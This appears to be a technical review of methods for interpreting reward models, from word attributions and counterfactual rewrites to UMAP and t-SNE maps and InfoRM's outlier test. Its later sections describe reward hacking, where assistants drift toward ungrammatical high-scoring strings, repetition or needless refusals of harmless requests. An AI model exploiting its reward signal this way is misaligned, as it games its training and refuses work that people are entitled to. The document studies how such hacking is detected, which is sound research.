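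The word-level findings come from two pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In the first pair, the user says that getting drunk feels good. The chosen response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness as an alternative, and the rejected one expresses happiness that the user is enjoying the alcohol.

| Response | Word | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | alcohol | 0.078 | 0.718 |
| Chosen | mindfulness | 0.072 | 0.290 |
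| Chosen | breaths | 0.057 | 0.204 |
| Rejected | alcohol | 0.005 | 0.136 |
| Rejected | drink | 0.003 | −0.141 |
| Rejected | enjoying | 0.008 | −0.033 |

Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to safety wording in context and not to isolated keywords. The SHAP values for "alcohol" support the claim that it doesn't respond to isolated keywords. A model that gave each word a fixed number of points would give "alcohol" the same value in both responses, but the value is five times as large in the chosen one. Showing that the supportive framing causes this difference would take another experiment, such as one that keeps "alcohol" in place and changes only the advice around it.

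The finer details are less reliable. LIME and SHAP give opposite signs for "drink" and "enjoying", the two words that would best support the claim that the model penalises encouragement to drink. In the chosen response, "using" has exactly the same SHAP value as its neighbour "mindfulness", and "deep" the same as its neighbour "breaths". The software probably removed each pair together and split the effect between the two words. If so, the 0.290 for "using" isn't evidence that the word matters.

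In the second pair, both responses suggest pranks on a schoolmate. One involves tricking a gullible person out of a wallet or phone, and the other involves putting dog poop in a locker. LIME gives only negative weights, the largest being −0.0035 for "gullible" and −0.0029 for "poop". Oprea and Bâra take this to mean that the model prefers implicit harm to explicit degradation. That interpretation fits the ranking, but the weights would fit the opposite ranking about as well, because "gullible" is in the response that the model preferred and the weights are only about a twenty-fifth the size of the largest in the drinking example.

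SHAP and LIME explain the model's score, and they can do so faithfully even if the score is bad. "Mindfulness raised this score" describes the model, and it describes what people prefer only to the extent that the model tracks their preferences. This model misranks between a sixth and two fifths of pairs, and at a ROC-AUC of 0.58 it hardly tracks preferences at all. The explanations are probably most useful on the pairs that the model gets wrong, where they can show which words contributed to the error, but both of Oprea and Bâra's examples are pairs that they say the model ranked correctly.

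### Rewriting a response along one quality

No single word carries a quality such as helpfulness, so deleting words is a poor way to test for it. Jiang and colleagues instead rewrite whole responses to vary one of 15 attributes, including harmlessness, clarity, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o lists the words in a response that bear on it, then rewrites the response around those words. It makes the higher-scoring response worse and the lower-scoring response better. Rewrites that reverse the ranking are called counterfactuals and show which changes are enough to overturn the preference, while those that leave it unchanged are called semifactuals.

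Jiang and colleagues tested three OpenAssistant reward models: two DeBERTa models with 0.4 billion parameters, v1 and v2, which differ only in their training data, and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. Oprea and Bâra's best model started from v2. Jiang and colleagues drew 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. In 69% of comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, at least one of the 15 rewrites of each response reversed the ranking. The figure was 80% for the helpfulness part and 33% for HelpSteer2, whose responses are much longer. Two methods without named attributes reached at most 26%.

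Nearly all of that advantage comes from improving the lower-scoring response. On the helpfulness data, random rewrites by GPT-4o raised that response above the other in 23% of comparisons, while targeted rewrites did so in 98%. Targeting didn't help lower the higher-scoring response, where random rewrites reversed the ranking in 84% of comparisons and targeted ones in 81%. Because almost any damage to a good response can reverse the ranking, such a reversal is weak evidence that the reward model is sensitive to the particular attribute in GPT-4o's instructions.

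Comparisons between attributes and between models are more informative. For each model, Jiang and colleagues ranked the 15 attributes by how often a rewrite reversed the preference. On damaged responses from the harmlessness data, the rankings for v1 and Pythia had a Kendall's τ of 0.68, while v2's ranking had a τ of only 0.16 with v1's and 0.10 with Pythia's. The attributes that mattered most to v2 included harmlessness and the handling of sensitive information. Of the three models, only v2 had trained on the harmlessness data, so the method recovered a known difference, which is the best evidence that it measures something real.

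It also revealed a difference between two models, v1 and v2, that both preferred a response declining to reveal who owned a phone number. v1's preference reversed when GPT-4o made the response less polite, less assertive or less relevant, among other changes. v2's preference reversed only when the rewrites targeted sensitive information or informativeness. The original scores did not show that v1's correct ranking had little to do with privacy.

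One of the rewrites led to a much cleaner test. GPT-4o had often made a cautious reply ruder by inserting "the hell" into a question such as "What do you mean?". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs and counted how often each model scored the rude version higher:

| Reward model | Rude version preferred |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 75% |
| DeBERTa v2, 0.4B | 56% |
| DeBERTa v1, 0.4B | 51% |
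| OffsetBias, 8B | 30% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, 8B | 15% |

When only two words are inserted, little else can explain a change in the score. The attribute rewrites alter much more of the text, roughly two words in three on the harmlessness data. GPT-4o was also instructed to make the response worse (or better) overall as well as on the named attribute, and it was given the model's original scores. A rewrite for clarity may therefore also change tone, length and accuracy, but the reversal is still attributed to clarity.

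### How many points harmlessness is worth

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how strongly a reward model rewards qualities that its developers intended and qualities that it picked up by accident. They compared an OpenAssistant DeBERTa model before and after training on HH-RLHF, apparently the same v1 and v2. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response in the dataset as having or lacking 19 features. Harmlessness and helpfulness were the intended ones, and the other 17, which the paper calls spoiler features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how many points each feature was worth:

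score = α_prompt + Σ β_feature × (1 if the response has the feature, otherwise 0)

The separate constant for each prompt matters because scores are not comparable between prompts. Before training on HH-RLHF, harmless responses scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones whose other labels were the same. Afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that runs from about −8.5 to 6.2. The score increase for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, so training weakened this accidental preference but did not remove it.

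These estimates compare existing responses without editing them, and the harmless responses may differ from the harmful ones in ways that the 19 labels miss. But Jiang and colleagues found the same heightened sensitivity to harm in v2 by rewriting text. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

After training, the model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, and in 8% it reversed a ranking that it had got right before. Some of these apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response over the other in only 27% of pairs. Within that group, its labels agreed with the annotators' on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that it misranked both times. Either many of the human labels are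 noise or the two models share a bias. Someone using SHAP to explain a model's apparent error may therefore be explaining a reasonable ranking.

In a final test, Revel and colleagues used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect, so a more positive tone can change a ranking, though not often. The odds of a new error were 1.13 times as high when the chosen response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected one became more positive. (The paper's prose describes the second case as a chosen response too, but its notation marks a rejected one.)

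### Scoring every possible one-word answer

All these studies start from existing responses, so they can only find sensitivities that the researchers' edits happen to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this restriction in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a one-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench.

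The rankings differed widely between models. A 2-billion-parameter model had "love" and "wonder" near the top, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer had "freedom" first. The smaller model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the larger one's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also had ordinary words for minority groups among their lowest-scoring tokens, such as "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused the low scores for these group words. If such words appear mostly in rejected responses, the model may learn to score the words themselves lower.

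They compared these rankings with human ones from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things and concepts. Visitors had cast about 1.8 million votes on more than 7,000 items. The ten models scored the same items as answers to a similar prompt. Kendall's τ averaged 0.29 between a model and the human ranking and 0.55 between two models. "Black people" came around 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st in the average model ranking. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

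Replacing "greatest" with "worst" in the prompt did not simply reverse the scores, and many tokens scored badly on both prompts. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, but positive words are also more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, word frequency still had a significant effect in only two of the ten models for "best", compared with eight for "worst".

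Developers train a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model explained some of the differences in how reward models rank tokens, even after accounting for RewardBench position. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up that also uses the exhaustive search, examines this with controlled training runs.

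One-word scores may not carry over well to full responses. In the bleach example, "safe" contributes −2.0 by itself and 1.5 after "not", and a search over single tokens can only find the first number. Almost every word in a real response follows other words. The 2-billion-parameter model also gave "pathologist" nearly the same score as "killers", but this may not affect how it scores a paragraph about hospital work. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring two- and three-token answers for both the "greatest" and "worst" prompts, so the low scores for identity terms are not confined to single tokens. But that search covered only one model, and the strings also contained fragments of code.

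The same search found a high-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" that begins "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and ends "Cheers friend!", with hardly any grammar in between. It scored 9.68, compared with about 4.5 for the best single words on the one-word version of the question. During reinforcement learning, an assistant could in principle drift towards strings like this, so high scores for odd text are a reward hacking risk, but they are a poor guide to how the model scores normal text.

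### When the attention map and the edit disagree

An attention map may colour "alcohol" strongly even though deleting the word leaves the score unchanged. The head may be passing on a value that adds nothing along the reward direction, as with an attention sink. Or the model may use the word, but "drunk" in the same sentence supplies the same information. Deleting both words distinguishes these cases. If the score now changes, each word was making up for the loss of the other.

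A word can also be pale on the attention map and still move the score a lot when it is deleted. Its information may have reached the last token through other words in earlier layers. The deletion may also have made the sentence ungrammatical, which could itself have changed the score. To check for this, one can replace the word with a neutral one of the same grammatical type, or delete an unimportant word nearby and see how much the score moves anyway.

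If the effect survives such checks, the edit should count for more than the map, because only the edit tests what the score depends on. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, since both can highlight a word like "not" without showing that its effect depends on "safe".

No published study seems to have compared attention maps with edit tests word by word on a reward model. Zang came closest by plotting attention and masking text in the same model, but in blocks of a tenth of the sequence. It would not be difficult to take a few hundred preference pairs, delete each word in turn, and use Kendall's τ to measure how well the changes in the gap between the two scores agree with attention maps drawn in several ways. Until then, the nearest evidence is the low agreement that Jain and Wallace found in much smaller networks.

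## How UMAP turns hidden states into a two-dimensional map, and what it distorts

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) turns each hidden state into a dot on a flat map, placing similar hidden states mostly near each other. A UMAP map can cover thousands of responses, while an attention map covers one. The map is fairly good at showing which responses belong together. It is unreliable for judging how varied a group is, how far apart two groups are or how unusual a lone dot is, and it may not show the one direction in the hidden states that determines the score.

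### What to put on the map

The score depends only on the last token's final hidden state, so a map meant to explain the score should use that state rather than one from an earlier layer or an average over all tokens.

Giving every token its own dot can hide other patterns. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) trained GPT-2 on written versions of a decision task from neuroscience. Each prompt gave numerical evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicated which of the two to use in choosing "left" or "right". Lin used UMAP to map the last layer's hidden states at every token. The dots were arranged by the tokens' position in the prompt, with no apparent relation to the cue, the evidence or the choice.

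Another decision is whether to map the hidden states themselves or the differences between them. In a map of raw states, two answers about cookery may be neighbours because they are both about cookery. Subtracting the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's removes much of what the two have in common, and the difference is all that the score gap depends on:

r_chosen − r_rejected = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

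Each pair then becomes a dot, whose colour can show the size of the gap or whether the model ranked the pair correctly.

UMAP also needs a measure of distance, usually Euclidean. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two hidden states, so h and 2h count as identical even though w · h doubles.

The colours usually don't affect the layout, so the same map can be coloured by score, length, topic or the annotators' choice. Scores are not comparable between prompts, so a map of raw states should be coloured by each score minus the average for its prompt. Dots drawn last cover the ones beneath them, which can make a mixed region look like a single colour.

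### From distances to weights

UMAP first builds a network of neighbours in the full space, then arranges that network in two dimensions (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018).

For each point i, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours. Call the distance to the closest one ρ_i. Each neighbour j, at distance d_ij, gets the weight

μ_j|i = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

The closest neighbour has a weight of 1, and the others have less. The local scale σ_i controls how fast the weights fall. UMAP sets σ_i separately for each point so that the k weights add up to log₂ k.

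Suppose a point has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights must add up to log₂ 4 = 2. If x stands for exp(−1/σ), then 1 + x + x² + x³ = 2, which gives x ≈ 0.544 and σ ≈ 1.64. Two other sets of distances lead to the same weights:

| Distances to the four neighbours | Local scale σ | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.64 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 16.4 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
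| 101, 102, 103, 104 | 1.64 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |

In the second row, the neighbours are ten times as far away, but σ is ten times as large and cancels the difference. The map therefore doesn't preserve how spread out a group was, so a tight group of near-identical refusals and a loose group of varied essays can cover similar areas. In the third row, all four neighbours are almost equally far away, but subtracting ρ hides this, so the weights differ as much as in the first row.

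McInnes and colleagues use a local scale because they assume that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, called a manifold, and they treat any unevenness as stretching of that surface.

The weights can differ by direction, since j may be among i's nearest neighbours when i is not among j's. UMAP combines the two:

μ_ij = μ_j|i + μ_i|j − μ_j|i × μ_i|j

If the weights are 0.54 and 0.30, the combined weight is 0.54 + 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.68. If one weight is zero, the combined weight equals the other. Pairs that are not neighbours in either direction get a weight of zero, whatever the distance between them, so the network contains no direct measurement of the distance between two separate groups.

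### From weights to a layout

On the page, UMAP converts the distance between two dots y_i and y_j into a closeness between 0 and 1:

ν_ij = 1 / (1 + a ‖y_i − y_j‖^2b)

With a = b = 1, dots 0.5 apart have a closeness of 0.8, and dots 3 apart have a closeness of 0.1. In practice, the software fits a and b to a curve that stays at 1 up to a chosen minimum distance and then falls exponentially.

UMAP then moves the dots to make closeness on the page match the weights from the full space. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the layout, the published loss is

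loss = −Σ [ μ_ij log ν_ij + (1 − μ_ij) log(1 − ν_ij) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs. The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. With 10,000 responses there are about 50 million pairs, nearly all of which only repel. To save time, UMAP uses negative sampling: each time it pulls two neighbours together, it picks a few random dots and pushes one of the two away from them.

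This shortcut changes what the algorithm optimises. In *On UMAP's True Loss Function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) derived the loss that the sampling minimises and found that it differs from the published one by an amount that depends on the dataset's size. According to *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022), only about m log(k)/n of the published repulsion remains, where m is the number of random dots per pull and n the number of points. With m = 5, k = 16, n = 10,000 and a base-2 logarithm, that is 0.2%. Using the full repulsion would not improve the map, because in practice it pushes the dots too far apart.

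With so little repulsion, the layout does not reproduce the weights. Damrich and Hamprecht conclude that it reflects only which points are neighbours. In one test, the data already formed a two-dimensional ring, but UMAP still squeezed it almost to a line. In another, they inverted the weights, so that closer neighbours got smaller ones, and the map looked much the same. The exact weights in the table above therefore matter less than which points are neighbours.

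### Settings and chance

The number of neighbours, k, has the most influence on what the map shows. Small values bring out fine detail but tend to break the data into many pieces, while large values show broad structure but average the detail away. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP with few neighbours on random points from a solid cube, which has no groups, the map showed apparent structure that came from chance unevenness in the sample. They compare this to seeing constellations among the stars and advise care with small, noisy datasets. They also warn that UMAP's approximations can give poor layouts for datasets of fewer than 500 points, and many collections of test responses would be smaller than that.

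The minimum distance controls how tightly dots can pack. McInnes and colleagues call it an essentially aesthetic setting, so dense clumps are not reliable evidence that responses are very similar.

The starting layout affects where whole groups end up, because little pulls dots in different groups into the right relative position later. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, a rough map computed from the network of neighbours. Kobak and Linderman, whom Damrich and Hamprecht cite, attribute UMAP's reputation for preserving large-scale structure to this starting layout.

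The random seed matters because UMAP searches for neighbours approximately and samples its pushes and pulls. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) includes two maps of the same data, made with the same default settings. A second class appears to split a large class in two in one map but not in the other. UMAP is still more stable than the main alternative, t-SNE. On a dataset of a million cells, McInnes and colleagues found that a UMAP map of a 5% sample matched the full UMAP map more closely than any of the t-SNE sample maps they tried matched the full t-SNE map. But a stable method can still repeat the same errors in every map.

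### t-SNE and principal components

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) also matches closeness on the page to closeness in the full space, but it turns both into probabilities. Point i gives point j the probability

P_j|i = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_m exp(−d_im² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over all other points. A setting called perplexity, roughly the effective number of neighbours, determines σ_i. After averaging the two directions and rescaling, t-SNE moves the dots to bring a similar set of probabilities on the page as close as possible to these.

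Principal component analysis (PCA), by contrast, finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and uses a point's positions along the two as coordinates. Distances on the map are distances in that plane, though the plane may omit most of the variation. The axes are these two directions, whereas McInnes and colleagues note that UMAP's axes have no specific meaning. A PCA map of a reward model can include an arrow for the reward direction, w, and the arrow's length shows how much of w lies in the plane. UMAP bends the space differently in different places, so no single arrow would be right for the whole map.

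PCA is worse at separating groups. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) criticises researchers for using PCA to find clusters and for interpreting the distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances. Many people reduce the data to a few dozen principal components and then run UMAP or t-SNE. This is risky for a reward model because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance and may discard the reward direction.

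### Why sizes, gaps and outliers are unsafe to read

The clearest proofs concern t-SNE. Earlier work proved that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters on the map, but Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that clusters on the map do not imply well-separated clusters in the data.

The argument relies on a property of the formula for P. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ²), which cancels, so the map stays the same. Suppose points are 1 apart within a group and 4 apart between groups. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 16 to 101 and 116, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.77. Points in different groups were four times as far apart as points in the same group and are now only 7% farther apart, but t-SNE still draws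 the same two separate clusters.

Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and in this example it falls from 0.75 to 0.07. They prove that even a perfectly clustered map, with a score of 1, can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero. The same invariance also helps t-SNE filter out random noise in thousands of dimensions, because such noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. A clear gap on the map may therefore reflect a real difference in the data, but the gap's width does not measure the size of that difference.

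In a related experiment, Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. t-SNE produced strikingly different pictures depending on the changes. Their proofs do not cover UMAP, but UMAP was just as unstable on these datasets. It also drew much the same clusters for real cell data as for an altered version with far weaker separation, although the clusters moved.

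t-SNE can also hide outliers. Each point's neighbour probabilities must sum to 1, so even a very remote point has neighbours that pull it in. Bergam and colleagues divide an outlier's distance from the other points by the diameter of those points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller. They prove that for large datasets this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in a finished t-SNE map, however extreme the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. On financial data with 50 fraudulent users among 5,050, t-SNE mixed most of the fraudulent users in with the rest, while PCA mostly kept them apart. UMAP also gives every point neighbours, with a weight of 1 for the nearest, so it probably pulls outliers in too. This matters for reward models because InfoRM treats outlying responses as a sign of reward hacking.

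Conversely, a few ordinary-looking points can badly distort a map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one at the overall average. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than they are to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could change its clusters' shapes considerably. The results were similar for language-model representations of 2,225 BBC articles, a case closer to mapping hidden states. Adding 220 such points halved the t-SNE map's silhouette score for the five news topics, while adding 1,100 distant outliers caused no comparable drop.

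### The elephant dispute

Biologists use these maps heavily and have argued about them more than reward-model researchers have. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared maps of cells with the full measurements by listing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in both. The average mismatch was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

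They also picked small groups of cells in which every cell was equally far from the others, with some groups tight and others loose. UMAP scattered the tight and loose groups in the same way. The correct map of a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, is the unrolled sheet, but UMAP never recovered it and sometimes broke it into islands.

Chari and Pachter then built a program that forces any dataset into a chosen outline, such as an elephant. The elephant-shaped map preserved the distances between cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did, and it preserved the spread within each type better. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

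Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that it tested only distances. They counted how many of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were of its own type, and how many were also its neighbours in the full space. UMAP and t-SNE scored above 90% on the first measure and between 15% and 40% on the second. The elephant and PCA scored below 62% on the first and below 5% on the second. The researchers reached the same conclusions with a simulated dataset in which the cell types were known.

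Both papers are right about what they measured. The maps lose most exact neighbours, but the replacements tend to come from the same group. Lause and colleagues agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers must then test in the full space.

The 90% figure may not carry over to reward models. Cell types differ in many measurements at once, and most of the labels came from clustering the same data. A response is labelled chosen or rejected only by comparison with another response to the same prompt, so a chosen response to one prompt may be worse than a rejected response to another. A map of raw hidden states could group responses by topic very well and still mix chosen and rejected responses everywhere.

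Newer work has mostly confirmed the warnings about distance. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) proposes handling clusters and their positions in separate steps, because their relative positions and sizes on t-SNE and UMAP maps may not match the data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* adds that the maps can suggest trajectories that do not exist. A trail of dots from refusals to full answers would therefore not prove that the model represents helpfulness as a continuous scale.

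### A direction that the map can miss

Applying UMAP to a reward model raises a difficulty that cell data do not, because the score depends on a single direction, w, while UMAP chooses neighbours by distance across all 4,096 dimensions.

Suppose the 4,096 entries of h vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and w has length 1. The reward direction then accounts for 1/4,096 of the average squared distance between two responses. Two responses with the same score are typically about 90.50 apart, while two whose scores differ by 3 (a 95% preference for the higher-scoring one) are about 90.55 apart. Such a small difference would rarely change which responses are neighbours, so the map would look almost the same if the model had no preferences.

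Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and training may have stretched them along w, so the true share could be far larger. It is easy to calculate for any model with a fixed reward direction:

share of variance along w = variance of the scores / (‖w‖² × total variance of h)

where the total variance is the sum over all entries. If the scores have a variance of 9, w has length 1 and the total variance is 4,000, the share is 0.2%.

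A map's colours can also change smoothly from low to high scores without reflecting w. If longer responses score higher and length shapes the layout, the colours will follow length, and a reader might conclude that the model has organised its hidden states by quality.

One can avoid the problem by plotting w · h horizontally and the first principal component of what remains vertically. This map always shows the score, and one can see which other properties change with it. It will separate groups less neatly than UMAP does.

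### Checks on a map

The easiest check is to draw the map many times, for example with five seeds and with 5, 15, 50 and 200 neighbours, and to ignore any feature that appears in only some of the maps. In Chari and Pachter's data, whole populations of cells seemed to be present in only one of two conditions with one setting, but in both with another. A feature that appears in every map may still be a distortion, since any distortion built into the method will recur.

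A second check is to measure what share of each dot's ten nearest neighbours on the map are also among its ten nearest in the full space. With 2,000 responses, chance would give 0.5%. A value of 30% would be typical of the cell maps that Lause and colleagues defend, but it would mean that, on average, seven of a response's ten nearest neighbours on the map are not among its ten nearest in the full space. Calculating the share separately for each region of interest can reveal distortion that a good overall average hides.

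Shuffling the labels tests whether a pattern of colours could be due to chance. For chosen and rejected responses, the fairest method is to swap the two labels within randomly selected pairs, which keeps the topics and the number of each label the same. If neighbouring dots share a label no more often than they do after shuffling, the apparent pattern is not evidence of a difference between chosen and rejected responses.

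The most informative check is to train a probe on the full hidden states. Lin did this with the GPT-2 model whose map showed only token position. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, could recover the cue, the evidence and the choice from the last layer, with accuracy under shuffled labels as the baseline. Lin also found that a single entry of the hidden state could carry information about several of these variables, and that later tokens held more of the information relevant to the decision. The map had missed this information. Including every token made that likely, and a map of the last token alone might have shown more of it.

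In a reward model, w already reads out the score, so probes are useful for detecting other properties, such as whether a response is a refusal or contains a false statement. Probes need a separate test set, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually separate 4,000 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Both responses to a prompt should also be in the same set, or the probe may do well on the test set by recognising the topic.

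If a probe finds a property that the map does not show, the projection has lost it. If a probe cannot separate two islands on the map, the islands may be an artefact, but a linear probe can also fail because the boundary between them is curved. A nearest-neighbour classifier in the full space can detect such a boundary. The silhouette score is less useful here because it can be low in the full space even when a neighbour-based method produces a good layout, as *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* notes.

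## What maps and distances of hidden states have shown about reward models

The main finding from maps of reward models is about reward hacking, in which an assistant learns to exploit its reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that the resulting responses lie apart from the assistant's ordinary ones. They saw this pattern in InfoRM, a reward model they built to discard information irrelevant to preferences, but not in an ordinary reward model. Other researchers have measured how far a response's hidden state lies from typical examples of, for instance, harmless or verbose responses. The maps in this work use t-SNE, not UMAP, but most of the same cautions apply.

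### Forcing the hidden state through a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model computes its score from a hidden state with thousands of entries, many of which may have little to do with preferences. InfoRM first compresses the hidden state into a latent representation of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the score from those numbers alone. For each number, the model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and during training it adds noise by drawing the number from a normal distribution with that mean and spread.

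The training loss is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) + β × (KL for the chosen response + KL for the rejected one)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a response's distributions are from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. Each entry adds

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every response has no penalty, but it is pure noise. To carry information, its distribution has to differ between responses. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some response, the penalty is 3.8, which adds 0.38 to the loss when β is 0.1. For comparison, a model that guesses at 50% has a preference loss of 0.69. With this information bottleneck, storing a feature of the response lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference loss by more than the penalty adds.

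Miao and colleagues trained InfoRM and an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, starting from each of four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). On test pairs from the same data, the two reward models scored within half a percentage point of each other in seven of eight comparisons. On RewardBench, InfoRM scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher. Assistants trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter responses on the two datasets where the researchers measured length. The bottleneck therefore seems to remove some accidental preferences, although these results don't show what information it removed.

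### Hacked responses on the map

To look for reward hacking, Miao and colleagues collected responses from each assistant before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labelled a later response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. The researchers then used t-SNE to map InfoRM's latent representations of all the responses.

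They drew these maps for the four language models on 15 datasets, including general instructions, factual questions and safety prompts. They report that, across these models and datasets, the hacked responses are prominent outliers, while the other responses generated after reinforcement learning overlap with those generated before it.

GPT-4's labels are probably accurate descriptions of the responses. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used the same approach and report that human judges agreed with GPT-4 over 95% of the time. But GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the response, not the score. A response counts as reward hacking only if the reward model overrates it, and GPT-4 would have given a repetitive response the same label even if its score was low. Assistants also ramble and refuse before reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 did not label those earlier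 responses. If they are also outliers, the map detects repetition and refusals in general.

Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE pulls outliers in, but their result concerns isolated points. Hacked responses often resemble each other, as needless refusals do. If a hacked response's nearest neighbours are other hacked responses, t-SNE will draw them as a separate cluster, which would explain why the maps showed outliers. The maps are therefore decent evidence that the hacked responses form groups of their own, but not of how far those groups are from ordinary responses. A hacked response unlike any other could also appear among the ordinary ones.

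### Distance in units of ordinary variation

Miao and colleagues therefore also measured distance in the latent space itself, using the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the centre of a reference group, measured relative to how much the group varies in each direction:

D = √( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) )

Here s is a response's latent representation, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the responses from before reinforcement learning. If the entries are uncorrelated, one can calculate D by dividing each entry's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

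Suppose two uncorrelated entries have means of 0 and, across ordinary responses, standard deviations of 10 and 1.

| Response | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.61 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.000004 |

Response A is farther from the centre than Response B in Euclidean distance, but many ordinary responses are as far out in A's direction, while almost none have a second entry of 5, as B does. The covariance matrix also captures correlations, so if two entries normally rise together, a response with one high and the other low has a large D even if neither value is unusual by itself.

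The p-value is the probability that an ordinary response would be at least this far out. If the ordinary responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per entry. For two entries, the p-value is exp(−D²/2). Miao and colleagues flag a response if its p-value is below 0.01, which in this example means a D above 3.03. The cut-off for D rises with the number of entries. With 128 entries, a typical ordinary response has a D of about 11.3, and the cut-off is about 13.0.

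On one model and dataset, the researchers compared three distance measures. Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses clearly, Euclidean distance left them heavily mixed with the others, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses. Like response B, the hacked responses apparently differ from ordinary ones in directions where ordinary ones barely vary. This could also explain why t-SNE separated them when Euclidean distance from the centre did not. t-SNE compares responses with each other, so several responses near B could form a cluster even though B is closer to the centre than A.

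Miao and colleagues summarise the test by the share of responses it flags, which I call the outlier share.

If nothing changed during reinforcement learning, the outlier share would stay at about 1%. With an ordinary reward model, it started low, then rose sharply as training went on. Miao and colleagues tracked this share for all four language models on three datasets, and for Llama2-7B on all 15.

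Two preparatory steps make the exact share of outliers hard to interpret. The researchers first transform the latent representations with a mapping that preserves local structure and makes hacked responses stand out more. They also filter out extreme responses to bring the data closer to a normal distribution. This narrows the reference group, so the test may flag more than 1% of ordinary responses. One could check this by running the test on a fresh batch of responses from before reinforcement learning. A sharp rise in the share of outliers within a single training run is safer to interpret than the exact share, because the reference group stays the same.

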